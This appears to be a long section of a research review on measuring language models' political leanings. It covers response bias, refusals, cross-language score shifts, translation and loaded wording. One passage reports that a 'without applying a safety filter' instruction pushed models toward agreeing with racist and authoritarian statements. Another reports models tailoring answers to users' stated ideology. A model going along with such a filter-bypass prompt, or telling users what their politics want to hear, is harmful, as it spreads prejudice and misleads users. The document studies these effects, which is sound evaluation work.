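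Across 29 personality and risk measures, the average correlation between items fell as the share of reverse-keyed items rose, with a correlation of −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people. For models, Cronbach's alpha was 0.85 to 0.96 on scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, while the average correlation between items was about zero on balanced scales. The pattern held in all ten ways of asking the questions, including with the answer options reversed. A high alpha on a political scale where agreement is always right-wing could therefore come entirely from differences in how readily models agree with statements.

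Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė seem to contradict this. In their study, answers to forward and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively in all 31 models they checked, as they should. The models' tendency to agree was on average only 0.24 human standard deviations higher than the employees'. But the models answered as personas, whose different jobs and circumstances give a model reasons to express different attitudes. The models also saw all the questions at once, which makes it easier to answer consistently. Meyer and colleagues measured differences between models without personas, so both results can be correct.

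Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that the models' larger problem was avoiding the ends of the scale and choosing the midpoint too often. The standard deviation of a respondent's answers was 0.79 points for models and 1.19 for people. Reverse-keyed items cannot correct this, because the models' answers to them also shift towards the middle.

### Refusals as missing answers

A model may also decline to answer. Wachter and colleagues collected free-text responses to their 105 political statements and had another language model label each response with one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". They then used two item response models, one to estimate how likely a language model is to avoid each statement and the other to estimate its left-right position from the remaining answers.

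| Model | Refusals |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 92.6% |
| The same model trained to be liberal | 0.4% |
| The same model trained to be conservative | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 55.0% |
| The same model trained to be liberal | 3.5% |
| The same model trained to be conservative | 12.6% |

They conclude that ordinary models often avoid political questions instead of taking sides, and that tests which force an answer exaggerate bias. Counting refusals separately is clearly better than counting them as moderate answers. But ChatGPT's refusals do not show that it has no lean. It took a position in only about 820 of its 11,025 responses, and these may come from statements that are unusually easy to answer.

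Ignoring refusals is safe only under certain conditions. The usual one is that answers are "missing at random", which *A Debiased Machine Learning Single-Imputation Framework for Item Nonresponse in Surveys* (2026) defines as

y ⊥ r | x

Here y is the answer, r records whether the respondent gives it, and x stands for known characteristics, which in a model evaluation could be the topic and language of a statement. The formula means that among statements with the same topic and language, refusals are unrelated to what the answer would have been. The framework also requires every answer to have some chance of being observed, so if a model always refuses questions about abortion, asking more often does not help.

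Selective refusals can create a false difference between languages. Suppose a model would take the left-wing side on 60 of 100 statements and the right-wing side on 40, in both English and Spanish. In English it refuses to answer half of each group, so 30 of its 50 answers, or 60 percent, are left-wing. In Spanish it refuses to answer 10 of the statements on which it would take the left-wing side and 30 of those on which it would take the right-wing side, so 50 of its 60 answers, or 83 percent, are left-wing.

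The evaluator can calculate how much the refused answers could matter by assuming first that they were all right-wing, then that they were all left-wing. The left-wing share would range from 30 to 80 percent in English and from 50 to 90 percent in Spanish. These ranges overlap, so the data do not show that the model is further left in Spanish.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) calculates a range of this kind for the effect of giving a model a liberal instead of a conservative biography. For Claude Haiku 5.5, only about 78 percent of the question-profile combinations had all the answers needed for a comparison, and the possible effect ran from −0.045 to 1.146. Almost all of this range is positive, but it includes zero, so the missing answers could in theory remove the effect.

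Common shortcuts for handling refusals hide the problem. Sühr and colleagues (2023) scored missing answers as the neutral midpoint, which makes a model that refuses look moderate. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* excludes from its main analysis every question that at least one model refused completely. One of these questions asked respondents to place themselves on the left-right scale, and it was also the question people skipped most often (14.9 percent). The main analysis therefore compares models with Europeans on many values but not on the most direct measure of ideology.

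Sometimes the treatment of missing answers makes little difference. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) compares simulated and real survey respondents. On each of eight policy questions, about 13 percent of the real respondents gave no substantive answer. The study ranked 290 combinations of social group and question by how well the model reproduced the answers, and the rankings with and without non-response correlated at 0.90. This is reassuring for rankings, but it does not show that the size of a difference would be equally stable, and models' refusal rates can be much higher than 13 percent.

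A model's refusal may also differ from a person's missing answer because there may be no hidden opinion behind it. If so, the refusal itself is what matters to users. An evaluation should publish refusal rates for each language and topic alongside the political score, so that a model that refuses only right-wing requests is not mistaken for a neutral one.

### How far the personality results apply to politics

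Much of this evidence concerns personality, but political questionnaires use the same agree-disagree format, so response bias is likely to affect them too. The size of the bias may differ, since Meyer and colleagues found more on risk measures (0.51) than on personality measures (0.30) and did not test political items. Models' political answers may also have a clearer structure than their personality answers. Some personality items, such as "I like to go to parties", make little sense for a program without a body, but a model can assess a statement about taxes.

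Wachter and colleagues trained some models to be liberal and others to be conservative. The two groups scored on opposite sides of the original models, so the questionnaire items can detect a political lean that is known to exist. This is a useful check that researchers cannot perform on people, but it does not show that the items can detect small differences between ordinary models.

*Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) compared simulated participants with real people who had made the same decisions. The simulated participants' preferences were less varied in every setting. The differences between political groups were less stable, changing when the researchers added verbal labels to the ends of the answer scale. A factor structure found with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

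Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, tested 50 models without personas on 45 questionnaires, including several on political attitudes and values. The table shows how many factors they kept for each.

| Questionnaire | Items | Models with complete answers | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social dominance (support for group hierarchy) | 16 | 39 | 1 |
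| Right-wing authoritarianism | 22 | 31 | 3 |
| Moral foundations | 32 | 34 | 2 |
| Schwartz values | 30 | 35 | 3 |

Schwartz's theory has ten values, and this version of the moral foundations questionnaire has five foundations. Models may not distinguish all of them, but with about 35 respondents an analysis can find only the strongest factors. Dropping models with incomplete answers may also have changed the results. This removed 19 of the 50 models from the authoritarianism analysis, and they may be the models least likely to discuss politics.

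### A structure of the models' own

Language models' answers may still have structure even if a human factor model does not fit them. Sühr and colleagues argue in their position paper that researchers should look for traits that distinguish models from each other instead of assuming that human traits apply. Meyer and colleagues also warn against concluding that models have no stable dispositions.

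The best evidence that models' answers have the structure a questionnaire assumes comes from the 45 questionnaires. Plisiecki and colleagues calculated one score per questionnaire for each of 50 models. The single combination of scores that captured the most variation between models accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance. If the 45 scores were unrelated, only about 8 percent would be expected by chance.

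The dimension's meaning is less clear. Three people rated the content of 289 items without seeing the models' answers. Models high on the dimension tended to agree more with items about inner experience and less with socially desirable ones. But the six properties that the raters judged explained only 22 percent of the differences between items. Response bias may explain some of the rest. Models high on the dimension agreed more that their emotions feel overwhelming when they are upset and that they consider the people they work with to be friends, two statements with little in common except the direction of the answer. A tendency to agree cannot explain everything, because the same models agreed less with some statements about worry and loneliness.

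Stable answers would not show that a model's answers have the structure a questionnaire assumes. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė repeated their survey 20 times, and the median reliability across models was 0.87, compared with a published human figure of 0.78. But Meyer and colleagues found that response biases are also stable within models, especially within the same type of questionnaire. A model can therefore get the same score each time because it always agrees too much.

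A political dimension specific to models would be more convincing if it appeared separately in models from different developers, remained after researchers balanced the wording of the items, and predicted what models do in other tasks. Evaluators could then use it to compare models, even if it combined issues that voters keep apart. They should name it after the items it contains, because calling it "economic left-right" would encourage readers to compare models with voters, which the factor analysis does not support.

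## The same questionnaire asked in different languages

The most direct way to find out whether a model's political score depends on language is to give the same models the same questionnaire in several languages. Some researchers who did this found differences large enough to change which of two models appears further left, while others found almost none.

### The Political Compass in English, Spanish and French

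Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested three generations of OpenAI's models, Mistral Large from France, and Qwen-2.5 from China. They used the official version of the Political Compass in each language and got 3,711 usable answers from 3,720 planned requests. In the table, lower scores are further left on the economic axis and more libertarian on the social axis.

| | Economic: English | Spanish | French | Social: English | Spanish | French |
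|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 | −3.87 | −3.23 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 | −5.28 | −6.74 | −7.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 | −6.09 | −6.67 | −6.92 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 | −6.03 | −6.44 | −6.65 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 | −5.35 | −6.55 | −7.39 |

All five models are left of centre in every language, and only GPT-3.5 in French is outside the libertarian half of the scale. But changing the language moves the models in different directions, and it hardly moves Qwen-2.5. In French, GPT-3.5 is 4.78 points further right on the economic axis than in English, while GPT-5.2 is 1.72 points further left. A result for one version of a product may therefore not hold for a later version.

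To calculate these shifts, the researchers compared each statement with its own translation. They then checked whether a shift came from the whole questionnaire or from a few statements. They drew 18 statements at random from the 18 economic ones, allowing repeats, recalculated the shift, and did this 10,000 times. A wide interval of recalculated shifts means only that the shift depends heavily on which statements the questionnaire contains. In most research, such an interval describes sampling uncertainty, which is how much the result might change with another sample from the same population. It does not do so here because the 18 statements are the whole economic test, not a random sample from a larger pool.

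Mistral Large's economic score, for example, is 1.31 points further left in French than in English. The shift had a standard deviation of only 0.32 across the four runs, so repeating the test with the same statements would almost certainly give a leftward shift again. But the interval from resampling the statements extends from −3.19 to 0.94, because some statements moved the score left and others moved it right. With a different selection of economic statements, the model might have seemed further right in French than in English.

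The five statements that contributed most account for 57 percent of the movement between English and Spanish on the economic axis and 38 percent on the social axis. If every statement contributed equally, five would account for 28 and 12 percent. Some of these statements differ in meaning between the two official versions, but mistranslation does not seem to be the main cause. Before looking at any answers, the researchers flagged ten statements for changes in meaning. Those ten account for only 17 percent of the movement on the economic axis and 22 percent on the social axis, and removing them did not reverse any Spanish shift that had held up under resampling.

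### Which rankings really reverse

On each axis, four or five of the ten pairs of models switch order between English and another language. This happens easily on the economic axis because the models are close together. The average gap between two models in English is 0.58 points, while the average shift between English and Spanish is 0.80.

In Spanish, the economic reversals are much more convincing than the social ones. All four economic reversals involve Mistral Large, which is the furthest right of the five models in English and the furthest left in Spanish. It is 0.81 points to the right of GPT-4o in English and 0.84 points to its left in Spanish. On the social axis, the four models that switch places in Spanish are within 0.31 points of each other, about as much as a shift typically varies from run to run. GPT-4o and Mistral Large are only 0.06 points apart in English. Levy Yeyati and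 colleagues caution that models this close have no clear order, so a reversal between them means little.

### What survives a new translation or a new test

The researchers repeated the test with machine translations of the English original. The Spanish machine translation differed from the official Spanish version in 55 of the 62 statements. Thirteen shifts between pairs of languages had held up under resampling with the official versions, and twelve of them held up again with the machine translations, in the same direction. The exception was Mistral Large's economic shift in Spanish, which shrank from −1.72 to −1.19. Three of its four economic reversals remained.

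Paraphrasing had a larger effect. The researchers translated each questionnaire into German and back, which changed the wording of most statements. With the official wording, GPT-3.5's economic score had shifted 2.13 points to the right in Spanish, but this shift disappeared with the paraphrased wording. Four of the five models now scored clearly further left in Spanish than in English, whereas only Mistral Large had done so before. Four models scored 0.9 to 2.5 points further right on the paraphrased English questionnaire than on the original, which probably explains much of this change. These shifts are larger than the average difference between English and Spanish. However, the researchers collected the paraphrased answers in separate sessions, so the wording may not be the only cause.

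They also tried the Political Coordinates Test from IDRlabs. GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large all scored further left in Spanish on its economic axis, but only Mistral Large had clearly shifted that way on the Political Compass. GPT-3.5's shift to the right did not reappear. So the evidence that language affects scores is fairly strong, but a claim that a particular model is further left in Spanish needs support from more than one test.

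Levy Yeyati and colleagues call their result "non-invariance", but they acknowledge that they did not fit a latent-variable model or test measurement invariance in the psychometric sense. Five models would be far too few for a factor analysis. The economic and social scores had a correlation of 0.23 in English and 0.93 in French, but this difference doesn't show that the questionnaire has a different structure in the two languages. Two traits can be more strongly correlated in one language even if every statement works identically in both. In French, GPT-3.5 is also so far from the other four models that it could produce the high correlation almost alone.

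### A study that found almost no differences

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, used 239 statements from European voting advice applications in German, English, French, Spanish and Italian. They started with 15 models and kept only those that gave consistent answers. To test consistency, they checked whether each model clearly favoured one side across 30 repetitions and kept its position when they paraphrased the statement, swapped the answer options or changed the instructions. They also checked whether its answer changed when they negated the statement or replaced it with its opposite. These checks required 516,240 answers per model and language.

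Six models passed at least half of the tests on average: Phi-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B, Aya 23, Mixtral, Command R and GPT-3.5. For each statement, the researchers calculated the model's position on a policy issue, such as the welfare state, as

position = (answers in favour − answers against) / all answers

This measure runs from −1 to 1. They then combined eight issues into an overall left-right position and found no significant difference between English and any other language. They did find a few differences on single issues. Answers in German, Spanish and Italian were more favourable to environmental protection than answers in English, and three of the six models differed significantly between languages on the environment or the welfare state. Differences between models were much more common than differences between languages.

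### Evidence from more languages

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave seven open models the official Political Compass test in 14 languages, including Persian, Russian, Slovenian and Turkish. They presented each statement with 11 differently worded instructions, without changing the statement. Every model's scores differed significantly between languages. English answers were usually among the most left-wing and libertarian, while Turkish and Slovenian answers were often closer to the centre or further right. *Language-Dependent Political Bias in AI* (2025) also reports that ChatGPT's and Gemini's scores differed across 14 languages, and that ChatGPT's Persian score was an outlier.

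*Navigating the Political Compass* (Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin, 2025) is the widest comparison. It tested 15 models in 33 languages, the official languages of the 50 most populous countries, and also told the models to answer as a person of a given nationality. Levy Yeyati and colleagues, who summarise this work, report that a model's scores varied about two and a half times as much across languages as across assigned nationalities. The study used machine translations, so some of the variation across languages may come from the translations.

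Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) used the same set of statements in *Bias Beyond Borders*. They say that humans translated the statements, which conflicts with the account by Levy Yeyati and colleagues. On a scale from −10 (left or libertarian) to 10 (right or authoritarian), DeepSeek's average score ranged from −2.49 in Portuguese to 2.62 in Zulu. The 95 percent interval included zero in 18 of the 32 languages listed.

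Moral questionnaires also give different results in different languages. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave four models the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in eight languages and found substantial differences between languages. The psychologists who developed this version had reported measurement invariance across human populations, which is a good reason to choose it but does not guarantee invariance for models. Japanese and French people may understand an item the same way, but a model trained on much less Japanese than French text may interpret it differently in each language. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) gives results for an earlier version in six languages. Scores for care were high in most of them, while the other foundations varied more. The researchers treat these scores only as a supplement to their analysis of the models' decisions in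 moral dilemmas.

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, used questions from the European Values Study that human translators had prepared for surveys in eight languages, which avoided machine translation. They tested more than 30 models, kept the seven most consistent, and asked each of them 24 questions with answers on a five-point scale. They also varied the order of the answers, the symbols that label them and the last character of the prompt, which produced 5,760 versions of each question. On some questions, the models gave clearly different answers in different languages, but on others nearly all models agreed in every language.

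### Why the results differ

The table summarises the political and value studies that differ most in design.

| | Languages | Questions | Translations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy Yeyati and colleagues | 3 | Political Compass | Official and machine | Shifts of up to 4.8 points, in both directions |
| Weeber and colleagues | 5 | Voting advice applications | Originals and translations | No overall difference, a few on single issues |
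| Labat and colleagues | 8 | European Values Study | Human | Differences on some questions |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | 14 | Political Compass | Official | Significant differences in every model |
| Helwe and colleagues | 33 | Political Compass | Machine | Strong influence of language |

Screening probably explains part of the disagreement. A model that answers two English paraphrases differently can, for the same reason, answer differently in English and French. Weeber and colleagues removed nine such inconsistent models. But GPT-3.5 passed their screening, and it showed the largest shifts in the study by Levy Yeyati and colleagues. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but the contrast suggests that the questionnaire or the analysis matters too. Labat and colleagues also screened their models and still found differences between languages.

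Selecting for stability can also favour models whose answers depend little on the questions. Helwe and colleagues report that smaller models were more stable across prompts. A small model that answers almost at random would score near the centre of the Political Compass on average in any language, so it would seem very stable. Weeber and colleagues use negated and opposite statements, which help to exclude such models because a consistent model has to answer them differently from the originals.

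The choice of languages also matters. Weeber and colleagues deliberately limited their study to five Western European languages with plenty of training text. Nadeem and colleagues also report fairly close averages for these five languages, from −1.10 in English to −0.03 in Spanish, with overlapping intervals. Their highest scores were in Zulu, Xhosa and Tsonga, which have much less text available.

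These high scores may not reflect political views. Agreement is the right-wing answer to most Political Compass statements, so a model that understands Zulu poorly and tends to agree would seem right-wing. The scoring could also distort the results. A classifier labelled each two- or three-sentence answer and reported its confidence, which Nadeem and colleagues multiplied by 10 for strong answers and by 5 for moderate ones. The same strong disagreement would therefore score −9 in English and −5 in Zulu if the classifier's confidence were 0.9 and 0.5 respectively. Low confidence does occur in practice, as *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) lists 21 of one model's 62 Punjabi answers as low-confidence.

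Missing answers are another problem in less familiar languages. In Gurgurov and colleagues' study, the smaller Llama model gave nearly 60 times as many unusable answers in Russian as in English. Barmettler cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot Bard refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian, compared with 19 percent in English. But missing answers cannot explain why the larger Llama model was closer to the centre in Turkish and Slovenian, because it answered almost every statement in both.

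Distance between languages does not fully explain why the studies disagree, since the two that disagree most both include Spanish and French. The answer format may explain some of the rest. Weeber and colleagues recorded only whether a model agreed or disagreed, so a model that answers "agree" in English and "strongly agree" in French gets different scores on the Political Compass but the same score in their study. They also average a model's overall position over eight issues, so a move to the left on the environment can cancel out a move to the right on crime.

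The studies also used statistical tests that measure different things. Weeber and colleagues tested differences within each model by comparing the languages as separate groups, without matching each statement to its translation. Suppose positions on 32 environmental statements have a standard deviation of 0.5. Spanish lowers them by 0.1 on average, and the change varies between statements with a standard deviation of 0.15. Comparing the languages as separate groups gives a standard error of about 0.125, so the difference would not be significant. Matching the statements gives a standard error of 0.027, and the same difference would be clearly significant. A non-significant result therefore does not show that the languages are equivalent.

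Gurgurov and colleagues had the opposite problem, because their significance tests ignored the size of the gap between languages. The tests used only the order of the scores to compare the 11 from the different instructions in one language with the 11 in another, so if all 11 Turkish scores are higher than all 11 English ones, the result is equally significant whether the gap is 0.1 points or 5. This may explain why 53 of 91 language pairs differed significantly on the social axis for the larger Aya Expanse model, compared with 28 for the smaller one, even though the larger model placed nearly all languages close together. The researchers suggest that larger models distinguish more finely between languages, but a model that responds more consistently to different instructions would also produce more significant pairs.

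### Separating behaviour from translation

Good translation procedures reduce errors, but they cannot settle whether a remaining difference comes from the model. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models with public opinion in Asian countries, used a careful procedure. The survey interviews were in local languages, but the public data contained the questions only in English, so the researchers had people translate them and measured how well the translators agreed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also machine-translated some questions back into English and compared them with the originals.

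Back-translation catches omissions and obvious mistakes, but it can miss a change in political meaning. For example, if a translator keeps the word "liberal" in Spanish, back-translation returns "liberal" even if its political meaning has changed. Two independent translators could easily make the same choice. So the agreement Levy Yeyati and colleagues found between official and machine translations makes an accidental error in one of them less likely, but it does not rule out a problem that both share. The new translations in *Mind the Gap* may also differ from the questions survey respondents originally answered, which matters when comparing models with those respondents.

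A stronger design uses statements written in both languages. Suppose a model really answers 0.3 points further left in Spanish, and translating a statement in either direction moves its answers 0.2 points to the right. For statements written in English, the Spanish version is the translation, so the measured difference is

−0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1

For statements written in Spanish, the English version is the translation, and the difference becomes

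−0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5

The average of the two, −0.3, is the real difference in behaviour, and half the distance between them, 0.2, is the effect of translation. This works only if translation has the same effect in both directions and the two sets of statements cover similar topics. Weeber and colleagues used a collection of statements from several countries, and their regression controlled for whether a statement was a translation. Models responded differently to translated and original statements, though differences in topic may partly explain this.

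An evaluator could also vary the language of the instructions separately from the language of the statement. If a model's answers move left when the instructions are in Spanish but the statement stays in English, the translation of the statement cannot be the cause. The evaluator would still need to check the Spanish instructions, because a small change in how they describe the task could affect the answers.

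An evaluator could test the statements themselves by randomly assigning bilingual people to the English or Spanish version, so that both groups have similar views on average. If people answering in Spanish also seem 0.25 points further left, the wording is a likely cause, although some people may express different opinions in their two languages. Even if both groups scored the same, that would not show that the statements are equivalent for models, for the same reason that invariance among humans did not show this for the moral questionnaire.

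### Training in one language and testing in another

Weeber and colleagues changed the political positions of two models instead of only comparing scores. They selected 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing sentences from election manifestos written in English in seven countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and South Africa. They used each sentence with both orders of the answer options, giving 20,000 training examples. They trained left-wing and right-wing versions of Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimization, a method that makes a preferred answer more likely and a rejected one less likely. A left-wing version learned to agree with left-wing sentences and disagree with right-wing ones. Because there were equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing sentences, a model could not do well simply by agreeing more often.

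The training used only English, but the models' positions moved in all five languages, by almost the same amount in each. Shifts to the right were larger because the models had started on the left. The only significant difference between languages was in the right-wing version of Llama, on the welfare state.

Comparing existing scores could not have shown this. If a model scores the same in English and Spanish, its answers may depend on something the languages share, or it may have learned similar positions separately from left-leaning texts in each language. Training the model in English can distinguish these explanations. If the positions are separate, the English score should change and the Spanish score should not.

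The experiment also avoids much of the translation problem, because it compares each Spanish statement with itself before and after training. In the factor model,

change in answer = loading × change in trait

The intercept cancels out because it is the same before and after training. In the earlier example, every Spanish intercept was 2.75 instead of 3, a shift that no invariance test could detect. If training in English moves the trait from −0.5 to 0.5 in both languages, English answers rise from 2.5 to 3.5 and Spanish answers from 2.25 to 3.25. Both rise by 1, so the mistranslation does not affect the estimate of how much training carries over. Unequal loadings would still affect it. With a Spanish loading of 0.5, the same change in the trait would look only half as large as in English.

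The gap of 0.25 in this example remains after training, and the experiment does not show whether it comes from the translation or the model. Political training can therefore carry over completely even if a model has always been somewhat further left in Spanish. Levy Yeyati and colleagues similarly argue that one English training procedure need not have the same effect as everything a company does to its models in different languages.

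Other reasons for caution are that the two models, with about 3 and 8 billion parameters, are much smaller than leading commercial models, and that all five languages are Western European. The share of usable answers also fell after training, from 98 to 87 percent in French, although the two figures are averages over different sets of models.

Gurgurov and colleagues extended the evidence to more distant languages. They changed Llama 3.1 8B's internal activity while it answered, without training the model. To do this, they calculated the average difference in that activity between liberal and conservative English texts, then added or subtracted a multiple of it. This moved the scores in the intended direction in English, French, Romanian, Slovenian and Turkish. However, the liberal adjustment raised the number of unusable Turkish answers from 0.6 to as many as 32.8 out of 62, so the score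 then came from fewer than half of the statements.

Both experiments used English as the source language. Weeber and colleagues suggest that English may dominate the other languages because it makes up most of the training data, or that training in any language might carry over to all the others. Training a model on Spanish or Turkish manifestos and testing it in English would help decide between these explanations. This matters to developers because retraining a model in Spanish to correct its Spanish score could also change its English answers.

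## Changes of wording, framing and answer format within one language

Translating a question also changes its wording, so researchers cannot easily separate the effect of language from the effect of wording when they compare answers across languages. They can study wording on its own by varying it within one language.

A neutral rewording asks the same question in different words, such as "What is your view?" instead of "What is your opinion?", so any change in the score is measurement error. Politically loaded wording could reasonably change a person's answer, because it adds a judgement or a claim to the question. For example, "illegal immigrants" adds a judgement that "undocumented migrants" does not, and a question may open with a claim about the costs of immigration.

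A model that follows the wording of a question too readily may agree with two users who hold opposite views. Evaluators should therefore measure this susceptibility separately. Averaging over neutral rewordings makes a score more precise, but averaging over loaded ones makes the score depend on which loaded words the evaluator chose.

### Forced choices and open answers

Many early studies told the model to pick an answer option and write nothing else. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues challenged this practice in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). According to Faulborn and colleagues' summary of the results, models responded differently to the Political Compass when they could answer freely, and their answers also depended on the sentence introducing each statement.

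Faulborn and colleagues built these variations into their measure. They wanted a scale grounded in political science, so they added statements from the World Values Survey to those of the Political Compass. They used each statement in its original form, in a paraphrase by GPT-4 and in a version expressing the opposite view. They combined each version with each of ten introductions, which included a polite request, a question about whether the statement is true and a blank. With 89 statements, 11 models and three runs, this gave 88,110 responses.

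The models trained to follow instructions scored on the left whichever introduction the prompt used. The base models, which lack this training, were much less stable. The smaller Llama 2 base model scored moderately left when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right when the prompt asked it to "please respond". Base models also gave many unusable answers, so some of this difference may be noise.

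One introduction asked for a rating from 1 to 5. For eight of the eleven models, this produced a score far from the average for the other introductions, but the direction varied. One Falcon model moved to the right and one Llama model moved to the left, so no single correction could convert forced-choice scores into open-answer scores.

The choice of paraphraser mattered less. When Llama 3.1 instead of GPT-4 rewrote the statements, most scores changed by less than 0.1 on the scale from −1 to +1, although paraphrasing changed the scores of the two smallest Falcon models by 0.15.

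### Contested terms, premises and user biographies

*Framing the Narrative* introduced POLI-SHIFT, a set of questions that measures how much loaded wording shifts a model's answers. It covers ten topics, including immigration, abortion and the war in Ukraine, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The researchers tested seven open-weight models and three closed ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite). For each topic, they labelled one position "pro", such as support for military aid to Ukraine, and scored answers from 1 to 5, with higher scores for answers closer to that position.

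They varied three things:

- **Contested terms.** One version of a question mentions aid to "the Ukrainian government" after "Russia's unprovoked invasion". The other mentions aid to "the Kiev regime" after "Russia's special military operation".
- **Premises.** One statement says that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and another says that immigration lowers wages and takes jobs.
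- **User biographies.** The user gives their race, gender, age, education and political ideology before asking an ordinary question from a national election survey.

For terms and premises, the models answered both in multiple-choice format and in up to 50 words of text, which three judge models scored. The effect is

effect = average score with pro-side wording − average score with anti-side wording

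The table shows the average effect, with the range across models in brackets.

| | Multiple choice | Open text |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, open-weight models | 1.10 (0.51 to 1.55) | 0.66 (0.27 to 0.92) |
| Terms, closed models | 0.51 (0.16 to 1.01) | 0.31 (0.25 to 0.36) |
| Premises, open-weight models | 0.76 (0.37 to 1.26) | 1.68 (1.02 to 2.21) |
| Premises, closed models | 0.66 (0.34 to 0.92) | 1.22 (0.70 to 1.79) |

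Every model's answers shifted in the direction of the wording in both formats. The average effect across models and formats was 0.74 points for terms and 1.14 points for premises.

Contested terms had a larger effect in multiple choice than in open text for nine of the ten models. This may be because the only way to object to the phrase "Kiev regime" in multiple choice is to reject the whole statement, whereas an open-text answer can criticise the phrase and still support the aid.

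Changing only the terms sometimes moved a model's answer to the opposite side of the midpoint. This happened in 16.9 percent of question pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2 percent for the closed ones. The closed-model average comes almost entirely from GPT-6 Luna, which switched sides in 20.9 percent of multiple-choice pairs, compared with at most 0.9 percent for the other two closed models.

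In open text, 7.2 percent of all pairs reversed in the direction of the wording and only 0.3 percent in the opposite direction. Random inconsistency alone does not explain these reversals, because it would produce about as many in each direction.

The reversal rates are less reliable than the average effects. For the open-weight models, the reversal rate in open-text answers was 9.8 percent using the median of the three judges, but between 7.8 and 20.5 percent using a single judge. The average effects changed by only about 0.09 points. Scoring a lukewarm answer as 2 instead of 3 can turn a pair into a reversal while barely changing the average.

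### Why the premise effect is not a change of position

In the multiple-choice test, the two premise statements make separate claims, and the researchers reverse the score of the anti-side statement. A model that answers 4 to both scores 4 on one and 6 − 4 = 2 on the other. The effect is 2 points, although the model's position hasn't changed. The model may tend to agree with any statement, or it may rate both claims as true. For example, immigrants can pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits and still lower wages in some occupations.

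The open-weight models' answers averaged 4.29 for the pro-side statements and 2.47 for the anti-side ones. Reverse-scoring the second average gives 3.53, and the difference between 4.29 and 3.53 is the effect of 0.76. In about 20 percent of topic-country combinations, a model on average agreed with both sets of statements, and these cases produced 38 percent of the effect. Much of the rest probably comes from models that agreed firmly with one side and disagreed only mildly with the other, which is also a consistent position.

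The open-text version has a different problem, because its score mostly shows whether the model challenges the question's premise. For example, a model that simply answers "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" will write an argument against immigration, even if it would give a balanced answer to a neutral question. This may be why the effect is so large in this format. Users have good reason to care whether a model challenges such premises, but the 1.68-point effect does not mean that the premise moved the model's own position by that much.

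The biographies give clearer evidence of adaptation because the question stays the same. Answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points for the open-weight models, 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. Stated ideology accounted for 10 to 37 percent of the variance that the other variables left unexplained, while no other characteristic accounted for more than 2 percent. The analysis excludes Gemini, which gave usable answers to only 59 percent of these prompts and more often failed to answer when the user was conservative.

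A test may not be neutral even without the biography, since a model may still infer who is asking. It may also not be neutral with equal numbers of pro-side and anti-side wordings, because the two can shift scores by different amounts. Compared with the survey questions, pro-side wording raised scores by 0.74 points on average, while anti-side wording lowered them by only 0.23. Averaging the two would give a score about a quarter of a point above the survey baseline.

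### Varying many features at once

Debevc and colleagues varied the language, the introductory context, the instructions, the order of the question and options, and the labels on the options in the same experiment. They gave the Political Compass test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 14 languages. They also assigned political personas, such as a Marxist or a supporter of laissez-faire economics, and ran each model at three levels of numerical precision.

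With a persona, there are 134,400 possible combinations of these features, not counting the levels of precision. The researchers drew 300 combinations for each model, persona and level of precision using Latin hypercube sampling, which makes each setting appear about equally often. For example, each language appeared about 21 times in each set of 300. They could then estimate how much the score changes with one feature when the others vary too.

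They divide the variance of a score into two parts:

total variance = average variance within a prompt + variance between prompts

The variance within a prompt comes from the model's uncertainty about its answer. If a model agrees with a statement 55 percent of the time under one instruction and 45 percent under another, its average answer hardly changes. At a temperature of zero, however, it always gives its most likely answer, so it always agrees with the statement under the first instruction and always disagrees under the second.

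Debevc and colleagues found that in the larger models, the total variation stayed roughly the same at different temperatures, but at low temperatures more of it came from differences between prompts. An evaluator who gets identical answers in repeated runs at temperature zero has therefore not shown that the score is stable.

Language was one of the most influential features, often shifting scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the scale from −10 to +10. Instructions, option labels and option order also had noticeable effects, while numerical precision had the smallest. Reminding the model that it was taking a political test moved most results slightly towards the centre.

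Another introduction told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". It moved the models' social scores 0.59 to 3.12 points in the authoritarian direction when they wrote out an answer before choosing an option. On a four-step scale, agreement with a statement about the superiority of one's own race rose by 1.32 steps on average, and agreement with the statement about astrology rose by 1.20. This introduction is clearly not a neutral rewording, because it tells the model to go along with the statement.

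When the Qwen models reasoned before answering, they scored 0.33 points further left on the economic axis, and their social scores typically varied only about half as much between prompts. The runs with and without reasoning also used different temperatures and length limits, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

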